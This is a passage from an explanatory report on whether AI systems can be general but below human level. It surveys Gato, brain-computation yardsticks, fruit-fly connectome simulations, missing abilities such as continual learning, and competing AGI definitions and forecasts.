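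The formula describes how well a model predicts text, but no value in it marks human level, and nobody knows how to work out from a loss of 1.91 what the model can do. The formula also covers only what a model can learn by predicting text, and most of the objections start from this limit.

### Gato

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used the methods behind language models to train a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks. These included playing Atari video games, captioning pictures, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm.

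Gato's researchers turned all of its data into one long list of numbers. They converted pieces of words and button presses to numbers, sorted the angles of a robot's joints into 1,024 bins, and cut pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Gato then learned to predict the next item in the list when that item was text or an action, but not what it would see.

For the simulated tasks, DeepMind trained Gato on recordings of specialist programs that had learned each task by reinforcement learning. It used only episodes that scored at least 80 per cent of what the specialist could sustain. When Gato played a game, it was predicting which button a specialist would press next.

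On a scale where random play scores 0 and the specialist scores 100, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average person at 23 Atari games. A network of the same design and size trained only on Atari beat the average person at 44, so Gato's breadth reduced its Atari performance. Reed and colleagues also compared versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better after the same amount of training. They kept even the largest version small enough to control the robot arm in real time. In a LessWrong discussion, also titled *A Generalist Agent*, one reader estimated that the computation cost about $49,000.

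Another reader there asked whether it would be fair to call Gato AGI, and got the answer, "Yes. Sub-human-level AGI." Two days after the paper appeared, Nando de Freitas, one of its senior authors, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" But the rest of his message, reproduced in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, lists smarter memory, more modalities and innovative data as remaining work, along with bigger models. Smarter memory might well require a new idea, so his actual position was weaker than the slogan.

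Critics replied that Gato was a mimic that could not improve at an unfamiliar task by working out what would happen if it tried different things. If it had only learned to copy several hundred specialists, it would be much like the thousand single-trade programs imagined earlier, combined into one file.

The best evidence on this comes from four tasks that Reed and colleagues kept out of the training data. They trained a 364-million-parameter version a little further (fine-tuning) on a limited number of demonstrations of each task, then compared it with networks that had been trained on less data beforehand or none at all.

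- When the task was to swing up a pole or to assemble parts in a simulator, earlier training on everything helped most.
- For collecting apples in a maze, earlier training on similar mazes did just as well as training on everything.
- For a boxing game, a network with no earlier training did better than any of the others.

Training on text and pictures alone gave no benefit with the pole and made the assembly task harder to learn. Gato therefore did transfer what it had learned, but mostly to tasks that resembled old ones. The same was true of the robot arm, which in training had only put red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for a network trained only on those demonstrations. That is a big advantage, but a person had to steer the arm for two and three quarter hours to provide the demonstrations,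 whereas most children could do the task after a one-sentence instruction.

Gato could do about as wide a range of tasks as any program of its time, but it was poor at learning new ones. Calling it "sub-human AGI" was fair only if generality is defined by the number of tasks a program can do.

*Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still describes Gato as the agent with the most diverse training in sequential decision tasks. Its successors for robots and games usually start from a language model that already understands pictures, rather than from a bigger Gato. Several add practice to imitation because an agent that only imitates rarely recovers from its own mistakes, according to *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024). This is presumably because experts seldom make those mistakes or show how to recover from them. After further training by reinforcement learning,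 the agent in that paper picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated homes 83 per cent of the time. NaviMaster, another successor described in *OmniActor* (2025), also uses reinforcement learning to generalise better across screens and physical spaces.

Reinforcement learning is decades old, so this history fits better with the claim that no new idea is needed than with the claim that scale is enough.

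### Brains as a yardstick

Researchers can also judge the remaining distance by estimating how much computing a brain does and when machines will match it. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, which weighs about 0.02 grams and detects edges and movement. Computer programs needed roughly a billion instructions a second to do the same. A human brain is nearly 100,000 times as heavy, so Moravec estimated 100 trillion instructions a second for a person. He estimated about 100 billion for a mouse. At the same rate per gram, a bee's one-milligram brain would need 50 million.

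Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have enough power for a human mind in the 2020s, and a good graphics card now performs close to 100 trillion operations a second. His hardware forecast was excellent. But ordinary personal computers passed 50 million instructions a second in the 1990s, and nobody could make one behave like a bee.

In 2021 guicost, an intern at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tested the yardstick on a task that both bees and machines can do. *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* draws on an experiment in which honeybees learned to match a picture to an identical one, then had to match pictures by category: star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems or landscapes. They chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. A small neural network got 72.8 per cent on a similar task with five categories,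 where guicost estimates that the bees would have got 55 per cent.

The comparison of computing power counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic sums that computers do.

1. A bee has about a billion synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each passes on a signal once every three seconds or so, at 10 FLOP a time, that makes about 3 billion FLOP a second.
2. It has about a million neurons. If deciding when to fire takes each one 10,000 FLOP a second, that makes another 10 billion.
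3. The mushroom bodies, which handle much of a bee's learning, take up about a third of its brain, so their share is about 4 billion.
4. If a bee takes five seconds to choose a picture, it uses about 20 billion FLOP.

The neural network needed about 20 million, so the bee seems to use a thousand times as much computation to do slightly worse.

The weakest step is the assumption that the mushroom bodies do nothing else during those five seconds. A bee in a maze is also flying, avoiding walls and remembering the way out. An earlier estimate, cited in guicost, is that recognising images occupies between 0.3 and 10 per cent of the human visual cortex. If the task occupied 0.3 per cent of the bee's mushroom bodies, the network's advantage would shrink from a thousandfold to threefold. The 10,000 FLOP in the second step is also the middle of a range from 100 to a million. With the lowest values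 throughout, the bee would be about 20 times more efficient than the network.

The author acknowledges most of this and adds that bees seem to need far fewer examples than machines. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that the comparison was biased towards the machine. He guessed that an AI able to transform the economy might need one-twentieth of the computation of a human brain, rather than one-thousandth.

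That guess was meant for *Biological Anchors*, a forecast Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra assumed that running a transformative AI would take about as much computation as a brain uses, estimated how much computation training it would take, and calculated when somebody could afford it. A later essay on the report, also called *Biological Anchors*, explains that there is no direct way to get from the computation needed to run a model to the computation needed to train it. Cotra took 10¹⁶ FLOP a second for running, allowed about 10 FLOP per parameter, and got about 10¹⁵ parameters to train. The median date was around 2050. Using the bee result unadjusted moved it to 2035, though guicost recommended moving it only to about 2045.

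In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander finds that Cotra's forecast was nearly right about spending and the price of computation but badly wrong about algorithms. Cotra expected better methods to make each unit of computation 1.3 times as productive every year, but the real figure was about 3. Over five years, that compounds to a 240-fold improvement instead of a 4-fold one. With corrected numbers, a later version of the model gives 2030.

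This correction bears on step 5. Computation for training grew about 3.6-fold a year and methods improved about 3-fold, so on a logarithmic scale nearly half of the progress came from better methods. Most of these improvements were probably small refinements that anyone would call engineering, but at least one is in dispute. In 2024 developers began training language models to reason at length before answering, so that extra computation at the time of use also improved the answers. Alexander calls this a kink in the trend and doesn't think it amounts to a new paradigm. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replies that it explains much of the recent speed-up, and that it is the sort of surprise that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had said would upset such forecasts. If people can't agree whether a method already in use was a new idea, they are unlikely to agree on how many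 more new ideas are needed.

A simpler yardstick is the computation a person's brain does while they grow up. *Foom and Doom 1* gives an estimate of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which now costs roughly $200,000. GPT-4's training in 2022 used about 70 times as much, so a shortage of computation can't explain why it failed to learn everything a person learns. Either evolution gives a baby a very large head start, or the brain learns by a better method. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* favours the second explanation and argues that if the brain's algorithm differs in kind from a deep neural network, there is no reason to expect the two to follow the same scaling laws.

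### A fly's brain on a home computer

Research on fruit flies can help separate having enough computing power from knowing what to do with it. In 2024 a consortium published a connectome, or complete wiring diagram, of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026) reports a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Days later, a hobbyist's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) described simulating all 166,700 neurons in the male map faster than real time on a home graphics card.

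Some of these simulations are scientifically useful. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave every neuron the same simple properties and took the connections from the female's map. When they switched on the model's sugar-tasting cells, it correctly predicted which other neurons a real fly needs to start feeding. They confirmed some of its predictions in living flies by activating neurons with light.

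In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that every 15 milliseconds, the program read a few hand-picked neurons in the simulated brain and turned their activity into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". The virtual body already had controllers for walking and grooming. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty and eat when it touched sugar would have produced much the same video.

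In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, Elliott Abe, Lawrence Hu and Tuthill connected the wiring diagram of a nematode worm, which has only about 300 neurons, to a virtual fly's body. They used reinforcement learning to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked very realistically. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study, accepted that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy", according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

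The most careful attempt so far comes from the Janelia research campus in Virginia. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese-language report from a neuroscience conference, describes a model that links the nerve cord's motor neurons to each of the 96 muscles in the fly's legs and connects thousands of bristles and other sensors back to the brain. When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to turn, a group of neurons running down from the brain became active in a pattern like that seen in living flies. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked made it turn.

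As of 2026, models can reproduce parts of a fly's feeding, grooming, vision and walking, but nobody has a simulated fly that lives like a real one. A wiring diagram shows how many connections two neurons share, but not how strong each connection is, how long its signals take or how each neuron behaves electrically (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Simulations like Shiu's also keep their connections fixed, so they can't learn to prefer one smell over another, which real flies do easily.

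This is evidence against the idea that a brain is mostly a matter of size and parts, since engineers have plenty of computing power to model a fly's brain and a nearly complete list of its parts. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because useful AI doesn't have to copy a fly's brain, and language models are based very little on wiring diagrams.

### What present systems may still lack

Predictions about what AI can't do have held up poorly. In 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus complained in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* that an image generator asked for a horse riding an astronaut drew the astronaut on top, and that GPT-3 struggled with basic arithmetic. Later image generators can put the horse on top, and language models now do mathematics far beyond arithmetic. Bigger models trained on more data account for a good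 part of this progress. The longer chains of reasoning also needed the change of method in 2024. That change helped AI systems go from finishing tasks that take a person seconds to finishing tasks that take hours and, by late 2026, often a day or more.

Marcus was arguing more broadly against the belief that AGI needs only scale and no fundamental innovation. In *What game over for the latest paradigm*, he concedes that this belief remains popular largely because bigger models have kept doing more impressive things, but points out that this improvement doesn't have to continue.

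**Learning from experience.** Richard Sutton's more specific objection, which he made to Patel in 2025, is that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen. An animal does something, sees the result and adjusts if the result surprises it. Sutton is famous for arguing that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, and Reed and colleagues cite him for it. But he thinks language models are the wrong thing to scale because they depend so heavily on human knowledge.

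Developers have partly met this objection by using reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model makes repeated attempts, and training reinforces the successful ones. This lets a newer model design learn from consequences through an old method. The method works much less well when nobody can score the result quickly, and the learning normally stops when training ends.

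Yann LeCun wants systems to learn a world model, which predicts how a situation will develop and how each possible action would change it. He argues that predicting every detail is hopeless, since no one can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, so the system should predict a simplified description instead. Gato, which didn't predict its observations at all, clearly lacks the kind of prediction he thinks systems need.

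In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on fewer than 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data, though only with simple movements over short periods. The gap has therefore narrowed because researchers developed a different method and then scaled it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still presents reusable knowledge of objects and physics as something a general agent should acquire, and says only that such agents "may benefit" from predictive models. If LeCun is right, making present language models larger won't bring them to human level, but the missing method may already exist.

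**Continual learning.** People keep learning while they work, but a language model's parameters usually stay fixed after its release. Anything it learns while working on one customer's problem is lost afterwards unless it is stored outside the network. Continuing to train the model doesn't work well, because training a network on a new task tends to overwrite what it needs for old ones. Gato avoided this by training on a mix of all its tasks in every batch, but that doesn't help a system that meets its tasks one after another.

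Developers work around the problem with longer inputs, searchable notes and regular retraining. These work well for facts but less well for skills, just as notes on riding a bicycle are a poor substitute for having ridden one. The case that scale or a new method has closed the gap is weaker here than for any of the other alleged gaps.

By age thirteen, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or 150,000 times as many. Scale alone can't remove this difference in sample efficiency, because scaling means using more data.

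The comparison makes language models look like worse learners than they are, because the 100 million words leave out what a child's brain inherits from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. After its training, a language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, and guicost suggests that this, more than the training itself, should be compared with what a bee learns in its lifetime. New methods have also helped in narrow areas. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat the typical human score on a set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play on each, partly by learning a model of the game and planning with it. Earlier programs had needed hundreds of hours. But nobody has a comparable result for learning a profession.

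Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, considers poor generalisation the central problem. He told Patel in November 2025 that AI had been in an age of scaling from about 2020 to 2025 and was returning to an age of research, but with much bigger computers. He compares today's models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every trick. He thinks a student who also does well after only 100 hours of practice is likely to have the better career.

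Sutskever also thinks the term "AGI" misled people, because humans don't meet the usual standard for it. People start out knowing little and learn on the job. He imagines a successful system as something like a very bright and eager fifteen-year-old, which could then learn to be a programmer or a doctor. This is close to the view that a general intelligence can come first and reach human level afterwards through training. But Sutskever thinks building even the weak general system requires a scientific idea that is still missing. He would therefore accept that training could bring such a system to human level, but deny that anyone has one yet.

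If he or LeCun is right, the delay could still be short. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander estimates the wait for the next big idea using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If today is equally likely to fall at any point between one big idea and the next, there is a 25 per cent chance that we are in the last quarter of the wait. The time remaining would then be at most a third of the time already gone. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, appeared nine years ago, so by this rule the chance of an equally important idea is 25 per cent within three years and 50 per cent within nine. Alexander adds that companies already have the computers to scale up a new idea quickly.

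The rule is crude, and Alexander offers it mainly to people who assume that a missing idea puts AGI safely out of reach. It also estimates how long the next idea as big as the transformer will take to arrive, and that idea may solve a different problem and not be the missing one.

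## Where current AI systems stand under the competing definitions

Some researchers think AGI still needs a big new idea, while others think it arrived several years ago. Often they are judging the same systems and disagree mainly about what counts as AGI.

### Google DeepMind's levels

The DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* proposes the best-known scheme that allows a system to be general but weak. The scheme classifies a system as general if it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and as narrow otherwise. It rates performance separately, by the level the system reaches on most of those tasks.

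| Level | Performance on most tasks | General systems listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | None |

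The levels above Emerging compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English compares it only with people fluent in English. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so the paper classes them as "Emerging AGI".

"Levels of AGI" includes a formal category for sub-human AGI, called Emerging AGI, for systems that are general but less capable than a typical skilled adult. It describes the next level, Competent AGI, as the best match for what many people had previously meant by AGI.

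The table has less room for general systems below human level than it seems to, though. The Emerging level starts at the performance of an unskilled person, and the only general entry below it is for services like Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work. A machine with the abilities of a mouse would not fit anywhere in the table, however flexibly it learned.

In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that chatbots were already AGIs because generality is the key property. DeepMind's researchers answered that generality requires a certain level of performance, so a program that can do mathematics but often gets it wrong isn't general enough yet. The disagreement was smaller than it sounds, since both sides thought the chatbots were broad and DeepMind's label for them includes the word "AGI".

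Nobody can use the levels to grade a system exactly, because the paper proposes no benchmark and does not specify what share of tasks a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that there is no agreed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of tests.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) fill part of this gap in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a DeepMind follow-up. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, learning and social cognition. They propose giving people and AI systems the same unpublished tests and reporting what percentage of people a system beats in each faculty. The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems.

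Their comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, which can be a much easier standard than skilled adults. Suppose 5 per cent of adults are trained chemists, and a system outscores every non-chemist and a tenth of the chemists on a chemistry test. It beats 95.5 per cent of all adults but only 10 per cent of the skilled ones, so it rates only as Emerging when compared with skilled adults.

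### Five degrees of generality

DeepMind's table has only two grades of generality, while *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses five, not counting zero.

| Grade | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One speciality | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving cars |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
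| G.4 | Most domains of human cognition | None given |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None given |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model that could also use a computer, the same grade for generality. But they rate Claude higher for autonomy, for its power to affect its surroundings and for the complexity of the goals it can pursue. This is consistent with capability growing while generality stays the same, although such a coarse scale would also miss a modest increase in breadth.

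Like Chollet's definition, the top two grades base their range of tasks on what people can do, but don't clearly require human-level skill. An agent reaches G.4 if it can operate "successfully" across most domains of human cognition. The language models of late 2026 probably belong at G.4, unless "successfully" means as well as a competent adult.

### Scoring models against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests.

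Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a system that scores 100 in total counts as AGI. The researchers divide each ability's points among narrower skills. General knowledge, for example, has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
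| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in every ability and scored zero in one instead of four, so it was clearly broader. That zero reflects its lack of continual learning. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same two totals on the definition's website, and both models are now well behind the best ones.

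Each ability can earn at most 10 points, and GPT-5 already had all 10 for mathematics in 2025, so the proofs that AI has produced since then can't raise the score. The cap is reasonable in a test of whether a machine matches an educated adult, but the total doesn't show how far a system exceeds people in its best subjects.

The total also depends on the method of averaging. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes a stricter kind of average. One such average takes the square root of each score (as a fraction of 10), averages the roots and squares the result, which gives GPT-5 about 49 per cent and GPT-4 about 15 per cent. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, gives both models zero because each scores zero on at least one ability.

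If generality meant only having similar scores in every area, GPT-5 would count as less general than GPT-4, because the standard deviation of its ten scores is 3.1 points, compared with 2.7 for GPT-4.

### The dispute in Nature

In February 2026 Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. As Johnson reports, they sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They concluded that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and that few humans reach the third.

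Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes replies to some objections to the claim that current AI has general intelligence. Language models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. Models act only when somebody prompts them, but the Oracle of Delphi also only answered questions. Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him less intelligent, so motor ability isn't part of general intelligence.

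The chess comparison works for a skill somebody already has, but not if general intelligence is the ability to learn new things, because a learner who needs ten years for each game will master few of them.

Philosophers who commented on the Daily Nous post raised other objections. Daniel Story pointed out that the four researchers define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require transferring knowledge between domains and forming new goals in new situations, and he found the Delphi comparison too brief to address this. Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so it matters how a machine produces its answers.

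*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a published reply, argues that people built language models to predict tokens, and that this known mechanism explains their behaviour without inferring understanding. But a complete account of a chess player's neurons would also explain her moves, without showing that she didn't understand chess. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, which identifies mental states by what they do. DeepMind's levels avoid this debate by measuring only what a system can accomplish.

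In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute the evidence that AGI has arrived. They argue that benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well a system copes with novelty. In one experiment they cite, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models stayed confident. They also play down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems, partly because some of the problems were obscure. That objection doesn't apply to the most important results from later in 2026.

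*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the *Nature* piece for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters a great deal if AGI has to be human-level, because a model that is overconfident about news sources may fall short of human level but could still be generally intelligent. Maudlin's and Vannacci's arguments would rule out even a weak general intelligence, and so would Conner's if models can't transfer what they know.

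### Too uneven for one line

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea that AI systems progress along a single line from narrow to human-level to superhuman. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. To express that ability as one number, somebody has to list the goals and environments and weight each one. One set of weights might give a system an intelligence score of 3.56, and an equally sensible set might give a very different score.

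Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to using humans as the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so they ask why everyone shouldn't be measured against apes instead. Humans fail almost completely in the deep sea or in midair, which a dolphin could count against them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI's likely mix of superhuman results and surprising mistakes "strange intelligence". They conclude that a brilliant result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't guarantee ability on other kinds.

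Their argument still allows some rankings. GPT-5 was at least as good as GPT-4 in all ten abilities in Hendrycks's definition, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. The weights determine the ranking when each side is better at something, as is usually the case when people compare themselves with AI.

In November 2026 an AI-produced proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists other results from late 2026. AI proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can break down in finite time. It also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs that a computer can check, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

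AI has also nearly caught up with professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professionals with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

To test how well models judge research, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave them 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would give 50 per cent, with a standard error of about 5 points if each pair counts once, so even the best model was not far above chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

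The gap between AI systems and humans was widest on unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests systems on 135 new interactive environments that resemble simple video games. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the games combine novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. ddxgz reports in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, against a human baseline of 100.

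These scores are from spring 2026, and much stronger models have come out since. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* used the test's predecessor, a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, to illustrate the gap between neural networks and ordinary people. By the time ARC-AGI-3 appeared, AI had almost mastered those puzzles. A low score on a new test shows that a system is uneven at that moment, but the gap may close within a year or two.

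Physical skill has lagged for much longer. In spring 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* still listed making a sandwich among the things AI couldn't do.

### The language models of 2020 to 2023

GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the best candidates so far for an artificial general intelligence below human level. Their developers trained them to predict text, but they could also translate, summarise, write simple programs and explain jokes, though usually less well than a skilled person. People kept finding uses for them that nobody had planned.

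Current AI systems qualify as AGI under definitions based on the range of tasks a system can do. DeepMind's researchers called ChatGPT an Emerging AGI, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated its generality G.3, well above any program that only plays a game or drives a car.

Current systems do much worse if generality is the ability to learn, because they lose what they pick up in a conversation once it ends. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave GPT-4 no points for reasoning about new problems, which is close to what many people mean by general intelligence. A sceptic could say that its training data covered so many tasks that few were really new to it.

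These models could do more than repeat what they had read, so the sceptic's point is not decisive. A model that can write a passable sonnet about a user's broken dishwasher is combining things that are unlikely to have appeared together in its training. These models were therefore weak general intelligences in a modest sense, with a very wide range and a limited ability to go beyond it. They are better evidence than the honeybee that a general system can fall short of people, because they are artificial and their range overlaps much more with ours.

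Their abilities were uneven, however. GPT-4 could supply more facts than any person but failed at puzzles a child could solve. No one has built sub-human AGI in its simplest form, a machine that does everything a person does but a little worse.

### Mathematics before an insect's body

A honeybee can fly for kilometres, land on a flower swaying in the wind and build comb in the dark. No robot can do all of this, yet AI has passed people in much of mathematics.

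This strengthens the case against Brooks's plan to start with insect-level intelligence, at least for a machine that can learn from what people have written. The qualification matters because language models may have acquired some of the benefits of physical experience second-hand, from text by people who had spent their lives handling objects.

Animals are also less useful for predicting AI progress than they might seem, because AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis before anyone builds an artificial bee.

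Whether the missing physical skills count against AI's generality depends on the definition. Under DeepMind's levels, they count as a bonus, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". But much of what a bee does with its body depends on its brain, which predicts gusts, judges distances and corrects its course. Leaving out physical tasks therefore excludes most of what animals are good at. As with the human and the dolphin, neither a bee nor a language model is simply more general than the other.

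### What the definition does to forecasts

Metaculus runs separate forecasting questions on the arrival of "weakly general" and "general" AI. In both cases a single system must pass four tests.

| Type of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, including pictures and sound |
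| Language or knowledge | 90 per cent on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90 per cent on average across exams in many subjects, and at least 75 in each |
| Mathematics or programming | The 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics test | 90 per cent of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car from instructions |

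Most of the tests for a "weakly general" system require it to do about as well as people, so the term doesn't mean sub-human here. An artificial mouse would fail nearly all of the tests. Requiring a single system rules out a bundle of separate programs, but neither question directly tests whether the system can learn a new kind of task that nobody listed in advance.

The hardest requirement may determine when an AI first counts as general. An AI that could prove famous theorems would not qualify until it could also build the model car. A forecast for this question is therefore partly a forecast of robotic dexterity, which DeepMind's definition would not require.

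Small changes in wording can shift a forecast by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier, but it is 69 years later, a larger gap than most disagreements between optimists and pessimists about AI. Perhaps the word "occupation" made people think of all the responsibilities of a job such as surgeon or teacher, while "task" suggested something smaller.

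One person's forecast shows the effect of the definition more cleanly. In Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, who helped to write the Hendrycks definition, gives a 50 per cent chance that an AI will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. Suppose the score rises in a straight line from GPT-4's 27 in March 2023 to GPT-5's 57 in August 2025, and then in another straight line to 95 in December 2028. Changing only the pass mark gives these dates:

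| Score required for AGI | Date |
|---|---|
| 27 | March 2023 |
| 50 | January 2025 |
| 75 | March 2027 |
| 95 | December 2028 |

Raising the pass mark from 50 to 95 delays the projected date of AGI by almost four years, although the expected technology is the same. The straight lines are a simplification, but any steadily rising curve would give later dates for higher marks. Khoja and Hiscott also expect the remaining progress to need mostly ordinary research and engineering, which is close to step 5 of the argument. They made that forecast when the score for storing long-term memories was still zero.

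Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also given different dates for different standards. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes him as saying in 2023 that a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation within two or three years, that is, by 2025 or 2026. He later said that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. Some of the difference may come from a change of mind between the two predictions. The first has held up quite well. In a March 2025 Turing test that Johnson cites, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time.

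### How much warning a weak system would give

If general systems stay below human level for many years, people will have time to prepare after the first one appears. A rough estimate of that time can start from the growth in effective computation, which combines computing power with how efficiently programs use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year.

Suppose a developer had an artificial animal that needed only more neurons to reach human level. At tenfold growth a year, it would take about three years to close the 1,200-fold gap in neurons between a mouse and a person, and about five years to close the 86,000-fold gap for a bee. The threefold gap in brain size between a chimpanzee and a person would take less than six months.

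If the training data had to grow in proportion to the network, as they usually do for language models, the computation for training would grow with the square of the network's size and the waits would double. All these figures are based on the assumption that only size is missing, so they are closer to a minimum than a prediction. A missing idea or a slowdown in spending would lengthen the wait.

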